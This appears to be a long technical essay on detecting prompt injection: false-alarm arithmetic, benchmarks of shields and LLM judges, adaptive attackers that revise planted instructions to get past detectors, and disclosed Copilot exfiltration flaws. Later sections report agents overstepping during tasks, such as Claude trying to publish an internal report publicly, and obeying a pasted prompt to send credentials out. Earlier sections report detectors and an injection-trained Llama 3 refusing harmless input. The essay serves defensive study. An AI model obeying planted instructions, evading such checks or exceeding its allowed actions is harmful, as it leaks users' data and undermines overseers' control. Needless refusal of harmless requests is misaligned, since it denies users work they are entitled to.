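A prompt shield that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless documents can still be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Suppose the shop scans 100,000 documents, 100 of them poisoned. If its shield flags 90% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the rest, it produces 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of documents that are poisoned, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

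$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

When attacks are this rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Finding all 100 poisoned documents would raise the share of correct flags only to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. If an employee spent two minutes on each flag, checking the original shield's flags would take 36 hours and find 90 poisoned documents.

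In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) call this the base-rate problem and argue that existing detectors raise too many false alarms for practical use. The problem is worse for a company that hosts a model and scans everything its customers send. Much of that traffic is ordinary chat. Chat users have little reason to plant instructions against themselves, so nearly every flag on chat is a false alarm.

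### False alarms add up over a task

An agent that reads many items gives the detector many chances to be wrong. At 1% per item, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with 20 items is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

If the false alarm rate is 0.1% per item, the chance of at least one false alarm across 20 items is 2%. At 1% per item, the chance is 18%. It rises to 55% if the items are long documents that each need four scans and the 1% applies to each scan.

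These figures assume independent errors, but 20 order records share a format, so a shield that misjudges one may misjudge them all. False alarms would then affect fewer tasks, but those tasks would fail every time, even when the customer tries again. Real agents can also have far more than 18% of their tasks stopped, since four of the 15 detectors in Liu's tests stopped more than half of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

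### Why the word "ignore" sets off an alarm

Many attacks in training data tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. A detector can therefore score well in training by treating the word "ignore" as a sign of attack, whatever the rest of the sentence means. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) gave ProtectAI v2 a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. The detector put most of its attention on "ignore" and classified the question as an injection.

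To measure the problem, they built a test set called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then compared the ranks:

$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$$

Here $R_b$ is the word's rank among ordinary requests and $R_m$ is its rank among attacks, with 1 the most frequent. A large difference means the word is common in attacks and rare in ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed unsuitable words, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third each with one, two and three trigger words. The researchers checked each one by hand.

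The table shows their results. The attacks come from two other test sets, PINT and BIPIA.

| Detector | False alarms on NotInject | Attacks detected | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% | 15 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% | 787 ms |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |
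| PIGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% | 15 ms |

Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 flags almost nothing, and it misses most of the attacks it was tested on.

PIGuard is Li and Liu's own detector, which they first called InjecGuard. To correct for trigger words, they take an ordinary trained detector and feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flags is a false alarm. They then have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences from random combinations of the flagged tokens, add these to the training data and retrain the detector from scratch.

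The retraining was necessary because an earlier step had raised false alarms on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%. In that step, the researchers added attacks in 17 formats, such as emails and tables, which also raised the detection rate from 70.2% to 76.0%. Retraining from scratch cut false alarms to 12.7% and slightly improved detection. Training the existing detector a little further cut them only to 31.9%. A standard method for removing such shortcuts did about as well on false alarms, but lowered the detection rate to 65.5%.

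Li and Liu correctly say that their remedy needs no special dataset of tricky harmless sentences. But the same model wrote the remedy's sentences and the test sentences from the same prompt, so NotInject is an easy test for PIGuard. PIGuard still wrongly flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's outputs when Liu tested it.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that individual words cause these errors. The researchers added a trigger word such as "sudo" or "override" to harmless prompts and compared its effect with that of a technical word of similar length. A single trigger word increased false refusals by up to 50%, while the comparison words had no such effect.

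They also found a similar shortcut, based on position, in models trained to resist planted instructions. Given two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a version of Llama 3 trained this way refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90%. The original Llama 3 refused the second only 4% of the time. Planted instructions often come late in the training examples, so the model seems to have learned to reject whatever comes last. Retrieved pages often follow the user's question, so a shop could have this problem even without a separate shield.

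Lek and colleagues ran NotInject on general guard models. The percentages are false alarm rates for each group of 113 sentences.

| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
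| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Granite rose from 2 sentences to 12, while the other guards stayed near zero. The others differ by only one to four sentences, too few to rank them. These guards detect harmful content, not injections, so "ignore" is a weaker cue for them than for a prompt shield, and their low rates don't show that shields have overcome the problem.

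### How to choose a threshold

Granite's false alarms had an average confidence of 61% to 71%, so a threshold above the usual 50% would have removed many of them. It would also have let some harmful text through.

In theory, the shop could set the threshold from the costs. If $C_F$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a missed attack, it should flag a page when the probability of an attack exceeds

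$$\frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a false alarm costs 10p and a leak costs £50, the threshold would be 0.2%. This works only if the detector's scores are accurate probabilities for the shop's own traffic, and calibration tests by Lek and colleagues and by Biswas suggest they often aren't.

A more practical method is to start with the false alarm rate the shop can tolerate. For a rate of 0.1%, the shop scores 10,000 harmless pages and sets the threshold so that only ten score above it. It then measures the detection rate on known attacks at that threshold. Because the threshold depends on only ten pages, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A stricter target would need a larger sample.

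Two detectors are comparable only at the same false alarm rate, because either can catch more attacks by flagging more text. Jacob and colleagues therefore compared detectors at a rate of 0.1%. Their own detector, PromptShield (a separate project from Microsoft's Prompt Shields), caught 65.3% of attacks, while Meta's Prompt Guard caught 9.4%. Among the 100,000 documents, each would raise about 100 false alarms, but PromptShield would find 65 of the poisoned documents and Prompt Guard only 9. PromptShield probably owes some of that lead to being trained on another part of the same benchmark. The benchmark also leaves out tool calls.

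A threshold that suits one kind of traffic may not suit another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two Anthropic systems for blocking jailbreaks, both set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. On real traffic, the rates fell to 0.073% and 0.038%. A change of traffic can also raise false alarms. *PIShield* (2025) reports that several detectors had extremely high false alarm rates on long documents.

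The false alarm rate will probably change if the shop adds suppliers' manuals to its collection, so the shop should measure it again. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) proposes adjusting the threshold because different kinds of attack produce different detection patterns. The shop doesn't know in advance which kind of attack a page contains, but it knows whether the text is an email, a manual or an order record, so a threshold for each source would be easier to set.

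The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many documents are poisoned, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. If 1,000 of the 100,000 documents were poisoned instead of 100, 48% of the original shield's flags would be correct instead of 8%.

### Fast encoders and slow judges

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tests whether an LLM judge can be fast enough for live use. The three researchers work for GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, which uses such a judge to protect public service chatbots. Their test set contains 159 attacks generated by an automated attacker and 770 harmless prompts from real chatbot traffic, including commands that resemble attacks.

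The judge first sets aside any fictional or academic framing to identify the user's actual request. It then gives a provisional verdict, criticises it and gives a final answer with a confidence level. The table shows results at a threshold of 0.5. The false alarm rates follow from the paper's precision figures.

| Detector | Delay | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.04 s | 15.7% | 4.8% |
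| ProtectAI v2 | 0.04 s | 39.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.53 s | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 1.52 s | 86.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 2.02 s | 91.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 2.67 s | 83.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 4.04 s | 78.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 5.88 s | 89.3% | 3.6% |

Prompt Guard 2 and the Gemini 3 Flash judge each flagged 37 harmless prompts, so their detection rates are comparable. The judge caught almost six times as many attacks but took 50 times as long. gpt-oss-safeguard and GPT-5 mini can be compared in the same way, since each flagged 15 harmless prompts. GPT-5 mini caught 15 more attacks but took five times as long.

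The delays are only roughly comparable, because the small encoders ran on a laptop and the large models ran on their providers' servers. The attacks were chatbot prompts, and none were planted in documents. Many were harmful requests disguised as fiction or research, whereas Prompt Guard 2 looks for explicit attempts to override instructions.

The paper also reports that Amazon's prompt attack filter did worse than the judges, but its figures imply that the filter flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts. A fault in the test setup seems more likely than a product that flags nearly everything, so this comparison is weak evidence against the filter.

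The base-rate problem applies to judges too. In this test, 17% of the prompts were attacks, and about 98% of GPT-5.1's flags were right. With one attack per 1,000 prompts and the same error rates, only about 17% of its flags would be right.

Using more computation did not reliably improve the judges. Letting them reason internally before answering lowered the F1 of every judge that Le and colleagues tested. Combining two or three judges sometimes raised F1 slightly, but every combination of four did worse than the best combination of three of its members.

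*GuardNet* (2026) argues for small classifiers. Its group of small networks takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than LLM judges on the same hardware, although the judges have higher F1 scores. The speed comparison implies that each judge took about 20 seconds, and it is somewhat unfair because few developers would run a large model without a graphics processor.

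If a judge takes 1.5 seconds to check each item, the delay may be acceptable for one question. But when an agent reads 20 items one after another, the judge adds 30 seconds to the task, while an encoder that takes 0.04 seconds per item adds 0.8 seconds.

### Running checks while the model works

The shop can hide some of this delay by starting the check and the model at the same time. If the check takes $t_c$ seconds and the model $t_m$, the customer waits for

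$$\max(t_c, t_m)$$

instead of $t_c + t_m$. A two-second check alongside a three-second answer then adds no waiting time, although the shop pays for the answer even if it has to discard it.

This works for text that the software can hold back until the verdict arrives. The model can also plan an agent's next action while the check runs, but the software has to wait for the verdict before carrying out actions such as sending a message or issuing a refund, because the shop may be unable to undo them.

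An output check can also run while the model is writing. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) combined a check on the prompt with a classifier that monitored the answer as it appeared. The later version judges each new batch of tokens together with the user's prompt and can stop the answer partway through. By then, the user may already have read the beginning. This matters less for long dangerous instructions than for a short false answer such as "You have 90 days".

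Checking every batch gives false alarms more chances to occur within a single answer, and one is enough to stop it. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the probe's score over neighbouring tokens, 16 at a time during training, so that one suspicious word has less effect than a whole suspicious passage.

### Screening in two stages

Another way to save time and money is to check everything cheaply and send only suspicious items to a better detector. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$ and the first passes on a share $r$ of the traffic, the average cost per item is

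$$c_1 + r c_2$$

Suppose the shop's first check flags 95% of the poisoned documents and 5% of the harmless ones. It sends 5,090 of the 100,000 documents to a second check, which confirms 95% of the poisoned ones and clears 98% of the harmless ones. The shop gets about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones. It finds as many poisoned documents as the original shield did, with a tenth of the false alarms, and runs the expensive second check on only 5% of the documents.

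These invented figures assume that the second detector usually recognises the harmless pages that the first wrongly flagged, but two similar detectors may make the same mistakes. The second stage can also clear real attacks, as happened in Claude Code's auto mode.

Constitutional Classifiers++ uses this design. A probe on Claude's activations screens every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a second stage, where a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation. The system then combines the two scores:

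$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Both scores count because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on saved jailbreaks, the pair did better than two separate classifiers.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of queries. It would have refused 110 times as many if it had refused every query the probe flagged. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the figure in the paper includes all refused queries. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the false alarm rate may be lower.

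Most of the savings come from reducing the compute used by the first stage. An earlier two-stage version screened traffic with a small language model, which used about 77% of the system's compute because it had to read everything. Replacing that model with a probe cut the whole system's compute to about an eighth. Anthropic estimates that the current system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation of classifiers.

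Anthropic built the system to block jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, not to defend against poisoned documents. Page A's request for an order history and page B's false return period have nothing to do with weapons, so the refusal rate and the cost don't show how well a similar system would protect the shop.

If the shop rents its model and can't use a probe, it could still copy the design by putting a small encoder first and an LLM judge second. The judge would receive only what the encoder flagged, so the system could catch no more attacks than the encoder flagged. With Prompt Guard 2 at the setting Le and colleagues used, even a perfect judge would catch no more than 15.7% of their attacks. The shop would have to lower the encoder's threshold until it flagged nearly all known attacks, then check whether the judge could handle the extra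 traffic.

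## Do the checks hold against an attacker who keeps trying?

A shop that tunes its detectors to flag nearly all known attacks has prepared only for attacks that stay the same. Whoever planted the line in page A can reword it after each failure, or simply try it again, because an LLM may ignore an instruction once and obey it the next time. A score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure what an adaptive attacker, who revises the attack after seeing how the defence responds, can do.

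Retrying helps even an attacker who learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1\%$, 100 attempts give a 9.5% chance of success.

### One attempt and a hundred

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm. Planted instructions succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts. The benchmark tests whether the model obeys the instructions, so these figures measure the model's own resistance, not a prompt shield's detection rate.

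Rounding alone could explain why the result after 100 attempts is lower than the formula's 9.5%, so the gap doesn't show that persistence is less useful than the formula suggests. A true rate of 0.05% to 0.06% per attempt would round to 0.1% and give 5% to 6% after 100 independent attempts.

The model's weakness may also be concentrated in a few places. The benchmark has 19 scenarios. If attacks worked 1.9% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 18, the average success rate for a single attempt would be 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one attack had succeeded would be 85% in the weak scenario and still zero in the others, an average of 4.5%. A shop whose assistant resembled the weak scenario would face a much higher risk than that average.

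Older figures show that rounding can't always explain the gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for an earlier Claude model of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula would give 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. When targets differ in this way, the formula gives an upper limit on the success rate that retrying alone could achieve.

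The 100 attempts don't appear to have been adapted to Opus 4.7, although Anthropic calls them "adaptive". In the system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests) for its next model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic writes that Gray Swan took the attacks from a pool that expert attackers had refined against various models, and chose those that worked on several. The benchmark therefore measures repeated attempts with existing attacks, and can't show what an attacker would achieve by revising them against Opus 4.7.

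By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped using the benchmark because its models scored too well for the benchmark to distinguish them. Its replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which also came from an earlier competition. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, repeats these figures and says that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases, but that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible.

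### An attacker trained on earlier models

Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Gray Swan trained a version of it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. Some tests also used Anthropic's probes to detect planted instructions. The table combines figures from the two system cards, all for models that reason before acting.

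| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 2.34% | 24 of 40 | 0.43% | 10 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |

The attacker succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 60% of these scenarios, whereas 100 old attacks succeeded 5% to 6% of the time. The tests also differ in other ways. This one covers only coding, allows twice as many attempts, and favours the attacker, which had practised on the same scenarios. Even so, a developer who relied on the lower figure would have badly underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

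The probes are detectors, so the table also shows what a detector adds to a model that already resists attacks. They stopped at least two thirds of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still broke between 4 and 15 scenarios. The probes helped less when the models controlled a computer through its screen. Against Opus 4.8, the attacker broke 7 of 14 scenarios without the probes and 8 with them. Anthropic attributes the difference to a single lucky attempt.

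The best result comes from auto mode, which pairs the probes with the classifier that checks actions. In 129 browser scenarios with attacks from professional testers, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 without these safeguards and in none with them. Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past both layers separately, which is a good reason to combine them. But the scenarios were a curated set, and Anthropic doesn't describe the testers revising their attacks against auto mode itself. Even for attacks of the same kind, no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

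### Real injections on three views of a web page

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects planted instructions that Perplexity's AI browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. With older examples added, the collection has 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains the planted instruction, so a detector can't score well by recognising the topic or writing style.

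Different agents read the web in different forms, so each page comes in several views. HTML is the page's source code, Markdown is plain text with light formatting marks, and the accessibility tree is the outline a browser builds for screen readers. The researchers checked that the injection survived in every view.

The table gives detection and false alarm rates in percent. The detection rates are calculated from the paper's accuracy, F1 and false alarm figures. BrowseSafe-Guard is the researchers' own small detector, and the others are general models they prompted to act as detectors.

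| Detector | HTML: detected | HTML: false alarms | Markdown: detected | Markdown: false alarms | Tree: detected | Tree: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | 1.4 | 94 | 7.4 | 92 | 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 14.3 | 97 | 15.1 | 96 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 21.0 | 97 | 21.2 | 97 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 22.7 | 98 | 19.2 | 98 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 4.0 | 77 | 3.8 | 77 | 4.8 |
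| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 1.4 | 16 | 6.5 | 14 | 4.7 |

The strongest general models catch nearly all attacks but wrongly flag at least one in seven harmless pages. BrowseSafe-Guard does much better on HTML, but its false alarm rate is more than five times as high on Markdown. A team that tested it only on HTML would therefore greatly underestimate its false alarm rate on Markdown.

The view also affects which attacks a detector finds. In Markdown, detection fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for several subtler kinds of attack, but by only 4 for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions. Combining views can catch more attacks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B caught 74% in its best single view and 88% when a flag in any of the three views counted. The researchers don't report how many more false alarms this would cause.

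These detection rates may be higher than they would be for attacks in general. The researchers found their live examples with an LLM classifier and a list of suspicious patterns, then kept only pages that a panel of three leading models judged to contain an injection, so the test excludes any attack subtle enough to escape those checks. BrowseSafe-Guard was also trained on other pages from the same collection.

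The researchers then gave 15 of the models the attacked pages along with an ordinary task. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to classify it. Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged and obeyed the injection on about 16% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These results are a good argument for running a separate check, even with the same model, as long as the software acts on the verdict.

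### What happens when the injection changes after each failure

Chen and colleagues also built an adaptive attacker, BrowseSafe-Adapt. It starts with the injection on the page. If the agent doesn't follow it, an LLM uses the agent's response to revise the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all. The researchers ran it on 1,024 tasks against each of seven agents.

The third column shows the highest success rate that could be expected from retrying the same injection 64 times, calculated from the original success rate with the formula for repeated attempts.

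| Agent's model | Original injection | Most from retrying alone | With revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 85% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 85% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 32% | 95% |

For GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the final rate is far higher than retrying alone could produce, so revision must have produced better attacks. The comparison is rough because the lowest starting rates are based on five or six successes each. For Sonnet 5, the comparison can't separate the effect of revision from that of retrying.

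All seven agents look safe against the original injections, which succeed 4% of the time or less. These results are also a poor guide to which agent is safest. Kimi K2 looked more resistant than Sonnet 5 at first but ended up three times as easy to attack.

The attacker also succeeded more often when it only had to change the answer than when it had to make the agent change something, such as a file or a message. The success rates were 81% and 29% against GPT-5.5, and 41% and 8% against Sonnet 5. An instruction to quote 90 days to every customer is the easier kind of attack, while page A's instruction to send the order history away is the harder kind.

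In one of the experiments, the attacker had to get past a detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which scanned each Markdown page before an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could read it. The software replaced any flagged page with a notice.

| Measure | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
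| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages carrying the original injections, but an attacker with 64 attempts still succeeded on 84% of tasks. In nearly all of those successes, the revised page had passed the detector. Users would often have noticed nothing, because in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, the agent also finished their task.

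The attacker in this test had advantages that a stranger editing a refund page would lack. It received a detailed account of each failure, and the researchers reset the agent before every attempt. The figures therefore suggest what an attacker can achieve with good feedback, and a real attack on the shop would probably take longer.

Other defences have failed in the same way. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an October 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. According to the paper, the attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had previously been reported to stop almost every attack.

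### Nine defences and one exact filter

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, found one check that their adaptive attacker never beat. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and which the paper recommends. They put three secrets, such as an access code, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off. An attacking LLM posed as a user and tried to extract the secrets, sending ten messages per round and revising its approach between rounds. This is a direct attack by the user rather than a planted instruction, but it tests the same kind of persistence.

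One of the nine configurations had no defence. Five used a single defence that warns the model or screens its input, one used only a filter on the output, one used all the defences together, and one used all of them except the output filter. Each reply got a score from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret it revealed and smaller amounts for other parts of the system prompt.

| Single defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
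|---|---|
| Pattern rules and an LLM classifier on the input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| A stated order of priority between instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Output filter | Never, in 500 rounds |

The input check, the closest of these to a prompt shield, failed first. Short tests would have missed most of the failures. For example, the defence with security rules before and after the user's text had a worst score of 0.05 after 25 rounds, but that score later rose to 0.95.

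The output filter blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt. No attack got past it, whether it ran alone or with the other defences. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. With every defence except the output filter on, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.1, too low to include a secret. The paper's claim that only output filtering held is a little too strong, because a combination of fallible defences also protected the secrets for 500 rounds.

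The filter scored perfectly partly because of how the researchers measured leaks. Both the filter and the scoring check for exact matches, so a reply that reworded or encoded a secret would pass the filter and also count as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. They also tested only attacks, so the study doesn't show how often the filter would block a harmless reply.

Even with those reservations, an exact filter has a much easier job than a prompt shield. If $K$ is the list of secrets and $y$ is the reply, the filter blocks the reply when

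$$\exists\, k \in K : k \text{ appears in } y$$

The list is short and the developer knows everything on it. The attacker can ask for an access code in endless ways, but the code stays the same, and no argument in the text can change the result of a string comparison. A prompt shield has no such list, so it has to recognise any wording that might make the model misbehave, including wording nobody has used before.

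The shop could use an exact filter for the password to its order database. It could also block outgoing messages that contain a customer's order number, but would then need exceptions for messages to the customer herself. The filter has to be on the route the data takes, because one that checks only replies to the customer won't catch an order history sent through the messaging tool. An exact filter also can't deal with page B, because a rule against the phrase "90 days" would block a correct answer about a 90-day guarantee and miss "three months".

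### What is a beatable check worth?

Defenders can reply that these tests give the attacker too many advantages. Anthropic calls its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and can't practise on it directly. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that someone will notice.

A detector can therefore be useful as an alarm even if it is a poor barrier. Suppose each attempt sets off an alert with probability $d$, succeeds without one with probability $s$, and otherwise achieves nothing. If the shop shuts the attacker out at the first alert, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

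$$\frac{s}{s + d}$$

If a weak detector catches 30% of attempts, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the shop acts on its alerts, the attacker has about a 3% chance of ever succeeding. If the shop ignores the alerts and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts, that chance rises to 63%.

BrowseSafe-Guard also slowed attackers down, raising the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, counting every failed search as 64 attempts. This delay would be useful if each attempt meant editing a page and waiting for an assistant to read it, but much less useful against an attacker whose software makes all 64 attempts in an afternoon.

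The reply is weaker when the attacker can practise elsewhere. Gray Swan's attacker had trained on older Claude models and still broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5. Anyone can download Prompt Guard and test a planted line against it privately, so the shop might receive only the version that passes. An attacker who revises the line also lowers $d$ with each improvement, but $d$ is fixed in the formula.

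An attacker can also spread attempts across many victims. A malicious instruction on a popular web page may reach thousands of agents run by different people. If it worked once in 1,000 readings, 10,000 readings would produce about ten successes, and no operator would see a pattern because each would see only one attempt.

The shop also has to tell real attacks from false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 scanned documents, only 8% of the flags were right, so the shop couldn't sensibly ban every source that its shield flagged once. It could look for repetition instead, such as several flagged edits to the same page from one account within a week. That works for refund pages, where the shop can record who changed what, but an agent that reads the open web usually has no such record.

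## What have failures in deployed products shown, and what should stand behind the checks?

Microsoft's Copilot assistants are among the best-documented products in which planted instructions have got past the checks. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching her emails, files and chats, so it combines private data with text that strangers can send her. Between June 2025 and June 2026, security researchers disclosed three flaws that could have let an attacker steal data through Copilot. Microsoft has fixed all three.

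| Flaw | Data exposed | Checks that did not stop it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Emails, files and Teams chats | Injection classifier, link removal, list of approved domains | By June 2025 |
| Reprompt | Personal details and summaries of the user's files | A safeguard against leaks | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Emails, calendar entries and indexed files | Clean-up of the answer, list of approved domains | By June 2026 |

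EchoLeak is the closest to page A. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, an outsider could email planted instructions to an employee, and Copilot would retrieve them when she asked about a related subject, without her clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, lists the defences already in place. A classifier looked for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy allowed the page to load content only from approved domains. The classifier passed the email because it read like ordinary correspondence. The data then left through a Microsoft service that the browser policy allowed.

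The other two attacks began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. One click put the attacker's instructions into Copilot as if the user had typed them, so a shield that scanned only retrieved documents would have missed them. Reprompt affected the personal version of Copilot. The Hacker News reports that this version's safeguard against leaks covered only the first request in an exchange.

SearchLeak affected the business version. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that Microsoft's software cleaned up the answer only after the browser had started to display it. By then the data had already left, again through a domain on the approved list. The emails an attacker could reach included one-time login codes, which often stay valid for several minutes.

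These failures don't show that fixed rules are safer than a classifier. The link filter and the approved-domain list were also fixed rules, and they failed because they had gaps. Even a rule that no wording can bypass stops only the attacks it covers.

### What the disclosures leave out

We can't calculate a failure rate for Copilot's classifier from these three flaws, because researchers publish the attacks that work and the reports don't show how many others the classifier stopped.

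Microsoft says that nobody exploited EchoLeak before the fix, and that it has no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak. This is only partly reassuring, because an operator could look for signs of an attack through poisoned inputs and find none. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

Counts of blocked attacks would help, especially with an estimate of how many were false alarms. The closest published figures concern blocked actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at Gusto, a customer, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. It doesn't report how many of these blocks were correct. Anthropic also describes three serious actions that auto mode stopped when its own staff were using Claude, including an attempt to publish an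 internal report on a public site after an upload failed. In all three, Claude overstepped while trying to finish its task, with no attacker involved.

### When the user pastes in the attack

In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee what looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup work, but one step was for Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Checking Claude's actions against the user's request could not have stopped the attack, because the instruction was part of that request. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

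A detector that treats the user's intent as trusted had nothing to flag, because the theft was part of the user's request. AlignmentCheck checks whether an action fits that request, and the theft did. CausalArmor tests whether an untrusted passage influenced the action more than the user did, and here all the influence came from the user's message. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

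The 24 out of 25 result comes from one prompt, so it doesn't show how often Claude would obey others like it, but it does show that this attack didn't depend on luck. When staff later shared the prompt in the company's chat, someone pointed out that some internal agents read the chat, which made the prompt a poisoned input. The staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

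Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented the leak, such as blocking the outgoing connection or access to the credentials file. By August it had also added a rule to auto mode against sending secrets outside, even when the user asks for it. The rule doesn't depend on intent, but a classifier still has to recognise the action as a leak.

### Can people approve each action instead?

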